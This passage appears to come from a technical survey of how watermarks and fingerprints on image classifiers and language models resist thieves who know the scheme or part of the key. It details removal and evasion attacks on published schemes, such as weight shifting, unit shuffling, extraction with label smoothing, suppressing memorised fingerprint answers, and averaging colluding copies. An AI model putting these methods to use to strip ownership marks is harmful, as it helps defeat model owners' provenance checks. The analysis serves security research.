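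The program that generates the key can also limit its effective length. Bas and Furon examined the watermark from BOWS-2, an international contest in breaking image watermarks, whose key was a set of 30 secret directions in a space of 256 dimensions. Guessing directions close enough to the true ones would have been as hard as guessing a key of more than 1,050 bits. However, the program generated the directions from a 128-bit seed, so the effective length was 128 bits. This was still far too long for an exhaustive search, but a 20-bit seed would have been easy to find that way, even with the same number of directions and dimensions.

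### Reasons to assume a public scheme

Insiders are the most direct reason to assume the scheme is public. Lee and colleagues mention that a thief might get the model with an insider's help, and someone who can copy the weights can probably also describe how the company marks them. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* uses such a leak as its threat model, in which an employee discloses the whole system except the key. An insider might leak the key too, but one or two people can guard a short key, while everyone who maintains the training code may see the scheme.

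The thief may also recognise the scheme without being told what it is, since owners tend to reuse published ones. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a consortium of music companies, challenged the public to remove four audio watermarks whose workings it kept secret. For each, entrants received an unmarked song, the same song with the mark, and another marked song to clean. An online service told them whether an attempt had succeeded. Craver, McGregor and colleagues report in *Reading Between the Lines* that they defeated all four within the three weeks allowed. By comparing the two versions of a song, they found that one technology hid its data in pairs of faint echoes. They then searched patents and found what appeared to be the same design. The delays between echoes seemed to repeat every 16 frames, and the team took this pattern to be the secret key.

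A model thief usually has no unmarked version to compare and no service that reports whether an attack succeeded, so a secret model watermark could well last longer. But marked items can still reveal something about the scheme. In one track of a 2024 contest on removing invisible image watermarks, entrants were not told which method had produced the marks. The winning entry, *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), sorted the images by their visible or frequency traces and tuned the attack for each group.

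Litigation is another reason to assume the scheme is public. An owner who sues has to explain the check to the judge and to the defendant's experts, and after that the owner can't rely on the scheme's secrecy to protect other models. Keeping the scheme secret before the trial also weakens the evidence, because a dishonest owner could invent a check that the suspect model happens to pass. A timestamped commitment to the key, which Kahng and Liu also require, doesn't prevent this unless the owner has also fixed the procedure in advance.

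Ke and colleagues add that secret algorithms are expensive to replace. After a leak, the owner needs new software and perhaps newly trained staff, whereas a leaked key requires only a new key. This argument is weaker for models, because copies already in circulation keep the old mark whatever the owner replaces. Still, if a scheme depends on secrecy, leaking it endangers every model that carries it, rather than only the models marked with one key.

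### Secrecy as an extra layer

An owner who assumes the scheme is public need not advertise it. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who had heard from a former US official that the standard assumption was that "serial number 1" of any new device went to the Kremlin. Bellovin sees nothing wrong with keeping a design secret once it has been designed on that assumption, because secrecy is one more hurdle for the enemy, but he warns against relying on it. British codebreakers working on the German Enigma machine struggled because they did not know how its keyboard connected to its rotors.

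Not knowing the scheme hinders a model thief mostly through lost accuracy. Suppose three attacks together cover all the schemes the owner could plausibly have used, and each lowers accuracy by two percentage points. A thief who knows the scheme runs only the attack that fits, which reduces the running example's classifier from 93.8 to 91.8 percent. A thief who doesn't know the scheme can't tell which attack has worked, so has to run all three on the same copy. This reduces accuracy to 87.8 percent, below the 88.8 percent minimum under a five-point allowance. Secrecy therefore protects the watermark in this case, although any one of the attacks might have been enough to remove it.

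This calculation assumes that the losses add up and that no single low-effort attack defeats every scheme on the list. The second assumption looks doubtful for trigger sets, since Lee and colleagues found all 11 schemes vulnerable to evasion, in which the thief's service tries to detect the trigger images. The owner also can't know how long the secret will last. A sensible policy is to choose a scheme by testing it against scheme-aware thieves, then keep secret which scheme a particular model carries. Results against scheme-blind thieves are still useful, but only while the scheme stays secret.

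### Why a cipher's guarantee does not carry over

A scheme can satisfy Kerckhoffs' principle, have a long random key and still be easy to remove. To read a message encrypted with a good cipher, an eavesdropper needs the exact key, and a guess that is wrong by one bit is useless. A thief can remove a watermark by damaging it, without reading it, much as a radio operator can jam a broadcast without understanding it. Encrypting the hidden message keeps its meaning secret but doesn't make the mark harder to damage. Cox, Doërr and Furon (2006), in *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography*, therefore classify watermarking as a form of communication.

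They illustrate the difference with spread-spectrum watermarks, which add a secret sequence of n plus and minus ones to a signal. Earlier experiments had shown that an attacker can remove the mark and keep good quality with an estimate whose correlation with the true sequence is 0.4. Such an estimate has 70 percent of the entries right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Many sequences are that close, so the search space is only about 2^(0.12n), compared with 2ⁿ for a cipher. For n = 256, that is about two billion candidates. The search space shrinks further if the attacker has marked content. Bas and Furon found effective key lengths of over 100 bits for an attacker who had seen none, and much shorter ones once the attacker had some.

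The same reasoning applies to the language-model scheme of Christ and colleagues, in which the owner adds secret random amounts to the biases. If the thief's estimate of those amounts has correlation ρ with the true ones, the thief can cancel the owner's total by moving the biases 1/ρ times as far as the owner did. With a correlation of 0.4, that is two and a half times as far. Removal doesn't require learning the key, but a thief who knows nothing about it has to move the biases much further, which degrades the model more. How much harder secrecy makes removal depends on the model and the attack. A thief who uses model extraction may not need an estimate at all.

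A long key protects the owner against false claims. *TATTOOED* (2022), a scheme that spreads a message across the weights, puts the odds that another party could guess a 256-bit key and claim the model at 1 in 2²⁵⁶. That figure doesn't measure whether a thief can erase the message.

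## What knowing the scheme is worth to the thief

An owner who follows Kerckhoffs' principle assumes that the thief knows the scheme. The most direct way to measure how much this helps the thief is to have two thieves attack the same marked models, with the same weights and data, and tell only one of them how the owner made the mark. Lee and colleagues did this for trigger-set watermarks and found that the knowledge helped the thief a lot in some cases and seemed to hurt in others.

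### Two thieves and 55 models

Lee and colleagues used each of 11 schemes to mark models for five image datasets, which gave 55 targets. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs), CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Both thieves hold the weights, know that the model carries a mark, and have half of the test images, none of which the owner used for training. Neither has the triggers, and only the scheme-aware thief knows how the owner makes them.

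Both thieves fine-tune the stolen model for ten passes over their images, plus pictures from another dataset that they label with the stolen model. The scheme-aware thief adds imitation triggers. To make them, this thief trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce the images it receives, so that the stolen model also puts each output in a chosen class. The thief doesn't know which class the owner chose, so they repeat this for every class, which takes 3 to 12 minutes each. Fine-tuning on the imitations with random other labels should then break the link between the real triggers and their labels, if the imitations are similar enough to the real triggers.

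The table gives trigger-set recall for three of the schemes. The noise scheme covers photographs with a secret noise pattern, the unrelated-image scheme uses pictures from outside the model's task, and the content scheme adds something visible, such as a logo, to ordinary photographs. Each scheme gives all its triggers the same label. Lee and colleagues count an attack as successful if recall falls below 80 percent and test accuracy drops by no more than five points.

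| Scheme | Dataset | Recall, scheme-blind thief | Recall, scheme-aware thief | Did the scheme-aware thief's model stay within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | CIFAR-10 | 99.14% | 3.78% | yes |
| Noise | GTSRB | 84.46% | 5.63% | yes |
| Unrelated images | CIFAR-10 | 99.10% | 17.26% | yes |
| Unrelated images | CIFAR-100 | 92.80% | 0% | no |
| Content | GTSRB | 0.36% | 53.96% | yes |
| Content | CIFAR-100 | 13.20% | 75.20% | no |

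The fall from 92.80 percent to zero on CIFAR-100 counts as a failure, even though it looks like the most complete removal in the table, because the thief's model lost more than five points of accuracy (last column). The CIFAR-10 results don't have this problem.

Knowing the scheme helped the thief most against the noise and unrelated-image schemes, which were also the hardest for a thief without that knowledge. Lee and colleagues think using one label for all the triggers lets the model learn a general rule, which ordinary fine-tuning leaves intact. That would also explain why imitations work so well here. The model can unlearn a rule such as "noisy pictures are cats" from any similar noisy pictures, but there is no common rule to unlearn if it has memorised 100 separate labels.

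Knowing the scheme made a similar difference when the thief pruned the GTSRB model with the noise mark. When the scheme-blind thief removed the smallest weights, all the triggers still worked. The scheme-aware thief removed the weights whose activity changed most between ordinary pictures and imitation triggers, and recall fell to 0.27 percent. Most other models kept their marks under both kinds of pruning.

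### A thief is not an attack

The scheme-blind thief succeeded by fine-tuning on 36 of the 55 models. The scheme-aware thief succeeded on 39, by a count from Lee and colleagues' summary of results. That thief succeeded on six models where the scheme-blind thief failed, and failed on three where the scheme-blind thief succeeded. At face value, knowing the scheme let the thief succeed on three more models overall, but it made the thief less successful against the content scheme on GTSRB.

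Knowing the scheme can't make the thief worse off in that way, since the thief can ignore it. The worse result on GTSRB came from one particular use of the knowledge. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to the autoencoders, which imitated noisy images well but images with added content badly. A thief who ran both attacks on separate copies would succeed on at least one copy for 42 of the models, though without the triggers they might not know which copy to keep.

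Scheme-aware fine-tuning also failed at first against the unrelated-image scheme on GTSRB, leaving recall at 99.77 percent. When the researchers left out the extra pictures from the other dataset, without changing anything about the thief, recall fell to zero with no loss of accuracy.

A threat model defines a thief by their knowledge and resources, and an attack is one way to use them. An experiment tests only the attack, so the same thief may still succeed with a better one. About half of the 11 schemes were broken by kinds of attack that their own designers had already tried, but with settings that were too weak.

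The same caution applies to the scheme-blind results, so a gap between two attacks does not necessarily show a difference in what the two thieves can achieve. Against the noise scheme on CIFAR-10, one scheme-blind attack left recall at 99.14 percent, while an attack that used knowledge of the scheme left it at 3.78 percent. But Lee and colleagues' scheme-blind thief also tried model extraction, which left recall at 3.60 percent with acceptable accuracy, so this thief did not need to know the scheme.

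The unrelated-image scheme on CIFAR-10 is better evidence that knowledge matters. A thief who did not know the scheme tried four ways of hiding the mark, and all of them failed. Recall was 99.10 percent after fine-tuning, 95.26 percent after extraction and 100 percent after pruning, and a filter meant to spot trigger images did no better than chance. When the thief knew the scheme and used imitation triggers, recall fell to 17.26 percent after fine-tuning and 9.02 percent after extraction. Only the extraction result is below the 14.85 percent threshold that Lukas and colleagues calculated in *SoK* for their own version of this scheme. Even here, the value of the knowledge depends on the thief's other resources, because Lukas and colleagues removed the same kind of mark by plain extraction with far more images of the task.

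### Attacks built for one scheme

Imitation triggers more or less work against a whole family of schemes. Lukas and colleagues designed three attacks that each exploit a single design decision.

*Weight shifting* targets the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, in which the owner averages a layer's filters and reads each bit from the sign of a weighted sum of that average. The thief doesn't know the secret weights of the sums, but does know that every sum depends on the average alone. Suppose the thief subtracts c times the average from every filter. The new average is (1 − c) times the old one, so every sum shrinks by the same factor. At c = 1 the sums vanish, and above that they change sign, which turns every bit into its opposite. The differences between filters stay as they were, and some noise and further training recover much of the lost accuracy. (A thief would be unwise to flip every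 bit, since an owner who finds all 256 bits reversed has evidence as good as a perfect match.)

This was the only attack that removed the mark by modifying the stolen weights, on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Extraction also removed the mark, but without modifying those weights. Heavy regularisation, which penalises large weights and then repairs the model, failed on both datasets, as did Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a hidden trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

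*Feature permutation* targets DeepSigns, a scheme that stores its message in the activity of a hidden layer. The thief can shuffle that layer's units and rearrange the connections to the next layer to match, without changing the function the network computes. But the owner reads the message with a secret projection that depends on the units' original order, so after the shuffle it gives the wrong values. The attack doesn't reduce accuracy and takes almost no computing time. Regularisation and Neural Cleanse had also left this mark in place on both datasets. An owner who anticipates the shuffle might match the units to those of the original model and restore their order before reading the message, so the attack may defeat the published check without destroying the information.

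*Smooth retraining* targets DAWN, which protects models that customers can only query. The service deliberately answers a small share of queries wrongly and records them. A copy trained on the answers also learns the wrong ones, which serve as the triggers. DAWN tries to recognise a repeated image and return the same answer, so asking twice doesn't help. A thief who knows this sends several cropped or flipped versions of each image and averages the answers, since most versions will probably escape the deliberate error. Lukas and colleagues describe this as the only attack that removed DAWN's mark on CIFAR-10. Ordinary extraction and extraction into a different type of network both failed there, although both worked on ImageNet.

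In all three cases the thief uses a step of the published procedure and learns nothing about the key, so the owner would have had to change the scheme to stop the attack.

### One attack for all eleven

The same study also contains the strongest evidence that a thief may not need to know the scheme. Lukas and colleagues looked for a "dominant" attack, one that removes every mark they studied, so the thief needn't find out which one the owner used. No single attack did this on ImageNet, but a combination of two did it on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with no more than five points of accuracy lost.

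The first part is transfer learning. The thief takes a public network that someone trained for another task and trains it further on the stolen model's answers to images of the task. On ImageNet, the noise scheme and the Blackmarks scheme survived this step when it was used alone. The second part, label smoothing, blends the predicted label with an equal share for every class, which makes the trained network less confident. The two steps together removed all 11 marks, and neither uses any feature of a watermark.

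The result for DAWN on CIFAR-10 is less clear than the others. Lukas and colleagues write that transfer learning alone removed every mark on that dataset, but their detailed results show that DAWN survived it. They also explain that attacks that modify a model first need a copy of it, and that they made the DAWN copy by smooth retraining, which already removes the mark. If the combined attack began the same way, it relied on knowledge of the scheme in this one case.

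The result also benefits from hindsight, because the researchers picked the combination after seeing how each mark had responded to a long list of attacks. A thief who reads the study gets that knowledge without running the attacks, at least for the 11 schemes it covers. Someone facing an unpublished scheme would have to guess, though the guess might be a good one.

### What secrecy can still buy

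A thief with a single attack that works against every scheme doesn't have to run several on the same copy, so the copy loses less accuracy when the thief doesn't know the scheme. But the thief still needs more time and data than one who does. Transfer learning took about a quarter of the time of training from scratch on ImageNet and needs many images of the task, whereas shuffling the units of a DeepSigns model takes almost no time or data. The fastest successful attack also differed from scheme to scheme, so only a thief who knows the scheme can be sure of picking it.

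Knowing the scheme also lets the thief rehearse the attack. They can mark a model of their own with a key they choose, attack it, and count how many triggers survive. They can repeat this until the attack works reliably before using it on the stolen model. A thief who doesn't know the scheme can rehearse on published ones but can't tell whether the owner used any of them. This uncertainty may deter a company that would face a lawsuit if it guessed wrong, but it won't deter someone who loses nothing by being caught.

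Keeping the scheme secret therefore helps most against thieves who have little data or a lot to lose. It mainly increases the resources needed for the attack when the thief has plenty of task images and a spare graphics card.

### Ten schemes for language models

For language models, Nasery and colleagues assume from the start that the thief is scheme-aware, meaning the thief has the weights and knows everything about the method except the owner's random choices. The thief runs a service on the stolen model, and the owner can only send it queries. Each of the ten schemes they examine relies on secret queries and responses, known as a "fingerprint". Eight are watermarks in the sense used here, because the owner changes the model to create the responses. In the other two, RoFL and ProFLingo, the owner searches for unusual responses that the model already gives.

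The attacks exploit four weaknesses:

- The owner looks for a memorised response, more or less word for word. The thief's service can block the words that the model ranks highest at the start of an answer.
- A model is suspiciously confident when it recites something it has memorised. The service can therefore block words only when confidence is abnormally high, and ordinary customers notice little.
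- Queries that a computer search has produced look like gibberish. A small language model can recognise them as improbable text, and the service refuses to answer.
- A statistical watermark, which makes some word pairs more frequent in answers on a chosen subject, leaks into answers on other subjects. By comparing the stolen model with another language model, the thief can learn some of the favoured pairs and suppress them.

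Nasery and colleagues measured evasion as the share of secret queries on which the owner's check failed. To measure usefulness, they compared average scores with and without the attack on four standard tests, covering instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and general knowledge. Evasion was 100 percent for eight schemes, 94 percent for the ninth and 65 percent for the tenth. The case studies also include results for more lenient checks, such as accepting the secret response anywhere in the answer.

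| Scheme | Headline evasion | Evasion under a more forgiving check | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 95% | under 6% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | 100% | 100% | about 5% |
| FPEdit | 100% | about 90% | about 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | about 95% on one model, 70% on another | very little |
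| MergePrint, RoFL, ProFLingo | 100% each | not applicable, as the service refuses the query | very little |
| Domain-specific watermark | 65% | not applicable, as the check is statistical | 8 to 10% |

Some of these figures overstate the thief's success. Evasion of 65 percent means that 35 of 100 secret queries still passed the owner's statistical test. An unmarked model passes about one time in 100, so the owner would expect about one pass by chance. Thirty-five passes would be overwhelming evidence against the thief if the queries are roughly independent. Similarly, 95 percent evasion with 128 secret queries leaves about six recited answers, which may be enough evidence if the owner's responses are rare words. Nasery and colleagues note that an owner could combine several queries to strengthen the test, and they consider the statistical scheme more secure than those that rely on memorisation.

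EditMF held up better than most for a related reason. Its owner teaches the model invented facts, such as the protagonist of a novel that doesn't exist, and can ask about them in many wordings. The thief had to generate several answers to each query and suppress the name that kept recurring.

Nasery and colleagues did not test a thief who didn't know the scheme, so their results don't show how much of the success came from knowing it. The attacks suggest that knowing the family of schemes matters more than knowing the individual scheme. Refusing gibberish works against MergePrint, RoFL and ProFLingo, and blocking overconfident words works against most schemes that rely on memorised answers, although the researchers adjusted the settings for each. A thief could run both defences in one service without knowing which scheme the owner had chosen. The study covers models that answer as chatbots,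 not models that use tools or reason at length before answering.

### Newer schemes and the informed thief

Several newer schemes are claimed to resist thieves who know how they work. The claims differ in what the thief knows, and even more in how the thief uses that knowledge.

*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) hides bits in facts that a language model already gets right. To store a bit, the owner picks a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" and adjusts the weights so that the model's internal representation of "Paris" lines up with one of two secret directions, without changing the answer, "France". The idea is that a thief who wants to keep the model's knowledge will keep the mark too. Dai and colleagues write in the abstract that verification still works even when the adversary knows both the mechanism and the embedded signatures.

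In their experiment, the thief knows less than that. The thief knows the mechanism and the layers that carry the mark, but not which facts the owner used. The only attack is fine-tuning those layers. Afterwards, the owner read all 64 bits correctly from the weights and made at most two errors when reading them through queries, compared with about 32 expected by chance.

This is a good result against fine-tuning, but the attack uses almost none of the thief's knowledge. Dai and colleagues chose their facts from a public collection, preferring those on which the model was most confident. A thief who has read the paper could draw similar facts from the same collection and try to disturb their representations, much as Lee and colleagues' thief used imitation triggers. The tests also leave out shuffling the hidden units, which worked against DeepSigns. They do include distillation, but the thief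 trains the marked model on the answers of a larger or fine-tuned teacher model, rather than training a new model on the marked model's answers.

The claim still appears to rest on Dai and colleagues' own experiment. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses SEAL as related work but does not test it. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews attacks published by then, and none of those it lists targets SEAL.

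*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a more demanding test of a fingerprint that compares how two models process the same inputs from layer to layer. The thief knows the whole procedure for extracting and matching the fingerprint, but not the owner's 200 private inputs. The thief therefore collects substitute inputs and fine-tunes the stolen model with an added penalty for resembling the original on them. This reduced similarity on the private inputs only to a limited extent. For one of the two models, raising the penalty's weight from 5 to 10 reduced similarity little further and substantially damaged performance. This is only one attack, but it tests the knowledge that the threat model grants, because a thief who didn't know the scheme could not have carried it out.

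*SELF* (2025) computes a fingerprint from particular weight matrices in a model's first layers and assumes the thief knows exactly which ones. Fine-tuning meant to evade the check ruined the model before it changed the fingerprint much. *iSeal* (2025) assumes the thief fully controls the service the owner queries, and the owner relies on a secret kept outside the model. The reported verification rate is 100 percent under attacks that reduced the rate for earlier methods to zero.

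Other recent work uses the language of informed attacks without saying what the thief knows. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) places a mark in the steps that a model writes out before its final answer, and reports that the mark withstands "adaptive attacks". These attacks are fine-tuning, compressing the weights to lower precision, and rewording the output, all of which a thief could try without knowing the scheme exists. Checking for the mark requires the service to return probabilities for its most likely next words. A thief who knows this can switch them off, but the paper's threat model excludes services that return only text.

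Ding and colleagues similarly limit the attacks they consider. They store the mark in directions of the model's internal activity that matter for its task, and consider only attacks that preserve this "functional backbone". They argue that real thieves would rather keep a working model than rebuild its internals. That is plausible for a thief who doesn't know where the mark is, but a thief who knows the scheme has a specific reason to disturb those directions.

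In *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), a scheme whose triggers mix languages, the thief may know that a fingerprint exists but not "its concrete form or content". This could mean that the thief doesn't know the scheme, or only that the thief doesn't know the particular trigger prompts. In the second case, the claim could cover a thief who has read the paper.

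## What the thief knows of the secret key

A thief who has read the paper behind a watermark may still know none, some or all of the key. How much partial knowledge helps depends on how the owner generated the rest of the key. In the running example, the key is 100 abstract images with randomly drawn labels. A thief who gets hold of 50 can retrain the copy to answer those differently, but the copy will probably still match the key on the other 50, far above a threshold of 21 matches. The thief would need about 80 images to get below that threshold. If the owner had built every trigger from one secret pattern, a single leaked image could reveal the whole set.

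### Thieves who hold part of the key

Two recent papers test their watermarking schemes against thieves who know different parts of the key. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers from which other developers build classifiers. The key consists of a trigger pattern and a few hundred images. The owner trains the encoder so that adding the pattern to one of these images completely changes its list of numbers, whereas the list from an unmarked encoder would barely change. To check a suspect classifier, the owner sends it each image with and without the pattern and compares the confidence scores. A statistical test turns the differences into a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing such a gap in an unmarked model, and the owner concludes that the model was stolen if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

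The table shows two classifiers built on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10.

| What the thief knew | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 p-value | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.61% | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 76.44% | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
| The pattern only | 79.02% | 5 × 10⁻⁴³ | 68.81% | 6 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| The images and the procedure, but not the pattern | 84.29% | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | 69.13% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

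Knowing the pattern seems to have been useless to the thief, and on GTSRB the attack strengthened the owner's evidence. But this thief used the pattern to teach the encoder a second mark, hoping to overwrite the original. A more natural use would be to train the encoder to treat pictures with and without the pattern alike, which would directly counter the mark. The thief who knew the images had to invent a pattern and train the encoder to ignore that one instead. The owner's evidence was much weaker after this attack but still overwhelming.

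A third thief knew everything and also had some of the original training data. This thief trained the encoder to bring each image and its patterned version back together. A strong push ruined the classifier. A weaker one removed the mark on GTSRB and on a house-number dataset at a cost of about 20 points of accuracy, and on the other datasets it brought the p-values very close to 0.05. (Jiang and colleagues also describe the p-values at this setting as low, which is hard to reconcile with that.)

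With an allowance of five points, none of this refutes the robustness claim, but the attack was crude because its training objective contained only the removal term and nothing to protect accuracy. The owner's procedure includes a term that protects accuracy by keeping the encoder's output on normal images close to that of a reference model. A thief who knows the whole procedure could reuse that term, with the stolen encoder as the reference. In a further test, on encoders that the owner can query directly, Jiang and colleagues tried three learning rates. The two lowest had almost no effect, and the highest destroyed the encoder. However, the highest rate was a thousand times the middle one, and they tried nothing in between.

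*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark designed to survive model extraction. The owner shrinks one photograph from each of four secret classes, tiles the four into a single picture, and trains the classifier to put every such picture in a fifth class. For CIFAR-10, the four classes were airplane, cat, horse and truck, and the fifth was frog. In the main experiments, a copy made by extraction classified 98.75 percent of these trigger pictures as frogs. The detection threshold is 20 percent, and networks without the mark stayed below 8 percent.

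One thief, who knew only that the triggers combine four classes, tiled pictures from random classes, labelled them at random and fine-tuned the copy on them along with ordinary training data. Recall fell sharply and then levelled off above 40 percent. A thief who also knew which four classes to use reduced recall to 27.10 percent, which was still enough for the owner to win.

Yang and colleagues did not tell this thief the chosen answer, "frog", but the thief could find it by testing the copy on a few tiled pictures. Knowing it would help because about a tenth of randomly drawn labels are "frog" and so reinforce the mark. A thief who left out that label might well gain the remaining seven points.

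The four classes are also a weak secret. Yang and colleagues let a thief repeat the owner's selection procedure on three public datasets, and the thief found two of the right classes on one dataset, one on another and none on the third. But ten classes allow only 210 sets of four, or 5,040 if the order of the pictures matters. A thief could make tiled pictures for each set and look for a set whose pictures the copy almost always labels the same way. With 100 classes there are about 3.9 million sets, so this search would take much more computation.

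The two studies show that the evidence weakens as the thief learns more, but neither shows how much it would weaken against a thief who used that knowledge well. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in the designers' tests of older trigger-set schemes. Designers have little incentive to keep trying attacks on their own schemes after the first few fail.

### How a check gives the key away

An owner who checks a suspect service sends the trigger inputs to whoever runs it, although Jiang and colleagues call a thief with full knowledge "extremely improbable". A thief who logs the queries would see a few hundred images arrive twice, with and without the pattern, and could subtract one version from the other to get the pattern. The paper describes the procedure. In a check of a DeepTracer model, anyone who looks at the queries can see the airplane, the cat, the horse and the truck. In the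 running example, the thief also gets the labels, because the copy still gives the chosen label on nearly every trigger.

The thief may not notice a check among millions of ordinary queries, though 100 abstract images would be conspicuous in a service for classifying photographs. Removing the mark afterwards doesn't undo evidence the owner has already recorded. The loss affects later checks, such as those on appeal or against a second thief with the same marked model.

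Marks in the weights have a similar problem. Adi and colleagues point out that the owner can use the key of a scheme like that of Uchida and colleagues only once, since anyone who has seen it can remove the mark. They don't consider this a drawback if a judge runs the check and keeps the key secret. But a defendant's experts will probably ask to see the key too, and then the owner has to trust them as well as the judge.

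For other cases, Adi and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as publishing the commitment to the key before any check so that a thief who later sees the triggers can't claim them. But the thief can still use the triggers to remove the mark.

The owner can also embed several trigger sets and reveal a different one at each check. Because the images and labels are random, the thief learns nothing about the other sets from the one revealed, whereas one set of DeepTracer's tiled pictures would give away nearly everything about the others. But embedding too many triggers lowers the model's accuracy. Dividing the existing 100 triggers into five sets of 20 avoids this, but the thief can then defeat a check by removing less of the mark. For a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent, a set of 20 needs 8 matches, or 40 percent, while the full set needs 21 percent.

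The most ambitious remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic exchange that convinces a verifier of a statement without revealing anything else. The owner would prove that the suspect model gives the committed labels on the committed triggers, without revealing either. The verifier must also know that those labels are wrong, since any good classifier gives the right ones, and only a person looking at the images can judge whether a label is wrong. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner commit to about twice as many triggers as the check needs and publicly reveal about half, chosen by a hash of the commitments so that the owner can't pick them. If all the revealed labels are wrong, almost certainly at least half of the hidden ones are too. The owner embeds only the hidden triggers in the model.

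This has three drawbacks. Anyone can see from the opened triggers what the hidden ones look like, which is harmless for unrelated abstract images but not for triggers that share a pattern. The two sides also have to build the proof from the suspect model, so the thief must hand over the weights, and the owner loses the main advantage of a mark that works through queries. Finally, Adi and colleagues had no version efficient enough for practical use in 2018 and left finding one as an open problem.

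### Not knowing whether the mark is gone

A thief without the key can't tell whether an attack has worked. Suppose a thief has two attacks on the running example's classifier. Each has a 60 percent chance of removing the mark, independently of the other, and lowers accuracy by three points.

Without a way to test the result, the thief can run one attack and accept a 40 percent chance that the owner will catch them. Running both attacks on the same copy reduces this to 16 percent, but it also reduces accuracy from 93.8 to 87.8 percent, below the 88.8 percent minimum. If the owner publishes a detector, the thief can run each attack on a separate copy and test both. At least one copy will pass 84 percent of the time, with a loss of only three points of accuracy. In the other 16 percent of cases, the thief knows that both attacks failed and can keep the model offline or try something else. Five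 attacks of this kind would give the thief a clean copy 99 percent of the time.

Entrants in the Secure Digital Music Initiative's contest had this kind of help. An owner who lets the public check for a mark gives the thief the same help, unless the service limits the number of tests or the owner keeps a second key private.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2026), in *On the Vulnerabilities and Data-Free Removal of Watermarks in Batch Normalization Layers*, argue that because nobody can confirm a removal without the key, this uncertainty would normally deter a thief as long as the chance of success was not too high. They study models that several data owners train together without sharing their data, with marks in layers that rescale the signals inside the network. The thief may be one of the data owners and may have embedded one of the marks.

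A thief without the secret key can't use accuracy to tell whether the watermark is gone. In one experiment, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy by ten points but left 95 percent of the owner's bits readable. A thief who saw only the drop in accuracy might have concluded that the watermark was gone. The researchers' own attack, which needs no training data, reduced the matching bits to between 49 and 52 percent on all four models in the main comparison, which is about what chance would give, and lowered accuracy by only one to two points. In the researchers' view, an attack this reliable removes the deterrent, because the thief no longer needs to confirm the result.

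Suppose the thief gains G by escaping detection and loses L if caught. With a 60 percent chance of escaping, the thief comes out ahead on average only if L is less than 1.5 times G, but at 99 percent that limit rises to 99 times G. A large company with a reputation to lose might still hesitate at 99 percent, but few others would.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González had the keys when they measured removal, and they did not measure what deters thieves. A real thief has to assume that the stolen model will behave like the ones in the study. A copy that passes a public detector today could also fail a better one later. For example, a simpler attack on one of the two schemes makes all the scaling factors positive, but they found that an owner could undo it by restoring the signs from another copy of the model.

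### Comparison with an unmarked base model

A thief who has another version of the model can learn about the key by comparing the two, even without seeing a check. The key in the scheme of Christ and colleagues is the difference between the marked biases and the original ones, so a thief with the unmarked base model can compute it and undo the mark. The thief can also average the two models, which halves the total that the owner computes from the weights and defeats the check if the threshold is more than half the original total.

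A thief who has a base model of equal quality would have no reason to use the marked one. More realistically, the owner takes a public model, fine-tunes it and then marks the result. If the thief subtracts the public weights, the difference contains both the fine-tuning and the mark, so the thief knows the key only approximately. Moving the weights back towards the public model also undoes some of the improvements that made the model worth stealing. The more the fine-tuning changed the weights that hold the mark, the better the mark is hidden. If fine-tuning barely changed the biases, for example, a mark stored there would stand out.

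Threat models for language models differ in how they treat the thief's access to the unmarked base model. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) assumes that the base weights stay strictly confidential. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026), the owner keeps the base model, and the list of possible changes to the suspect model includes fine-tuning, pruning and compression but not merging with the base. *OpenMarkX* (2025) includes merging existing marked models with the unmarked one in its evaluation. Its own scheme also trains the mark to survive weight changes in the direction that seems most likely to erase it.

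### Several copies with different marks

An owner who licenses a model to many customers may mark each copy differently to find out which customer leaked it. Liu and colleagues mention that Mistral, a French developer, attributed one leak to an employee of an early customer. But a thief with two or more copies can compare them, which researchers call collusion. The thief usually wants to produce a model that the owner can't trace to any of the customers involved.

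The simplest method is to average the weights. If k customers average copies that carry independent marks like those of Christ and colleagues, each mark keeps 1/k of its strength, so three copies are enough to fall below a threshold set at half the original total. As k grows, the average approaches the unmarked base model. But with 50,000 biases and ten colluders, each colluder's total would still be about 70 standard deviations above an innocent customer's. An owner who has the weights and bases the threshold on the totals expected by chance could identify all ten.

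*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows in tests on image-generating networks that averaging differently marked copies can produce a model whose mark doesn't reliably match anyone whose copy was used. The paper describes this as a widespread weakness of current methods and proposes a defence.

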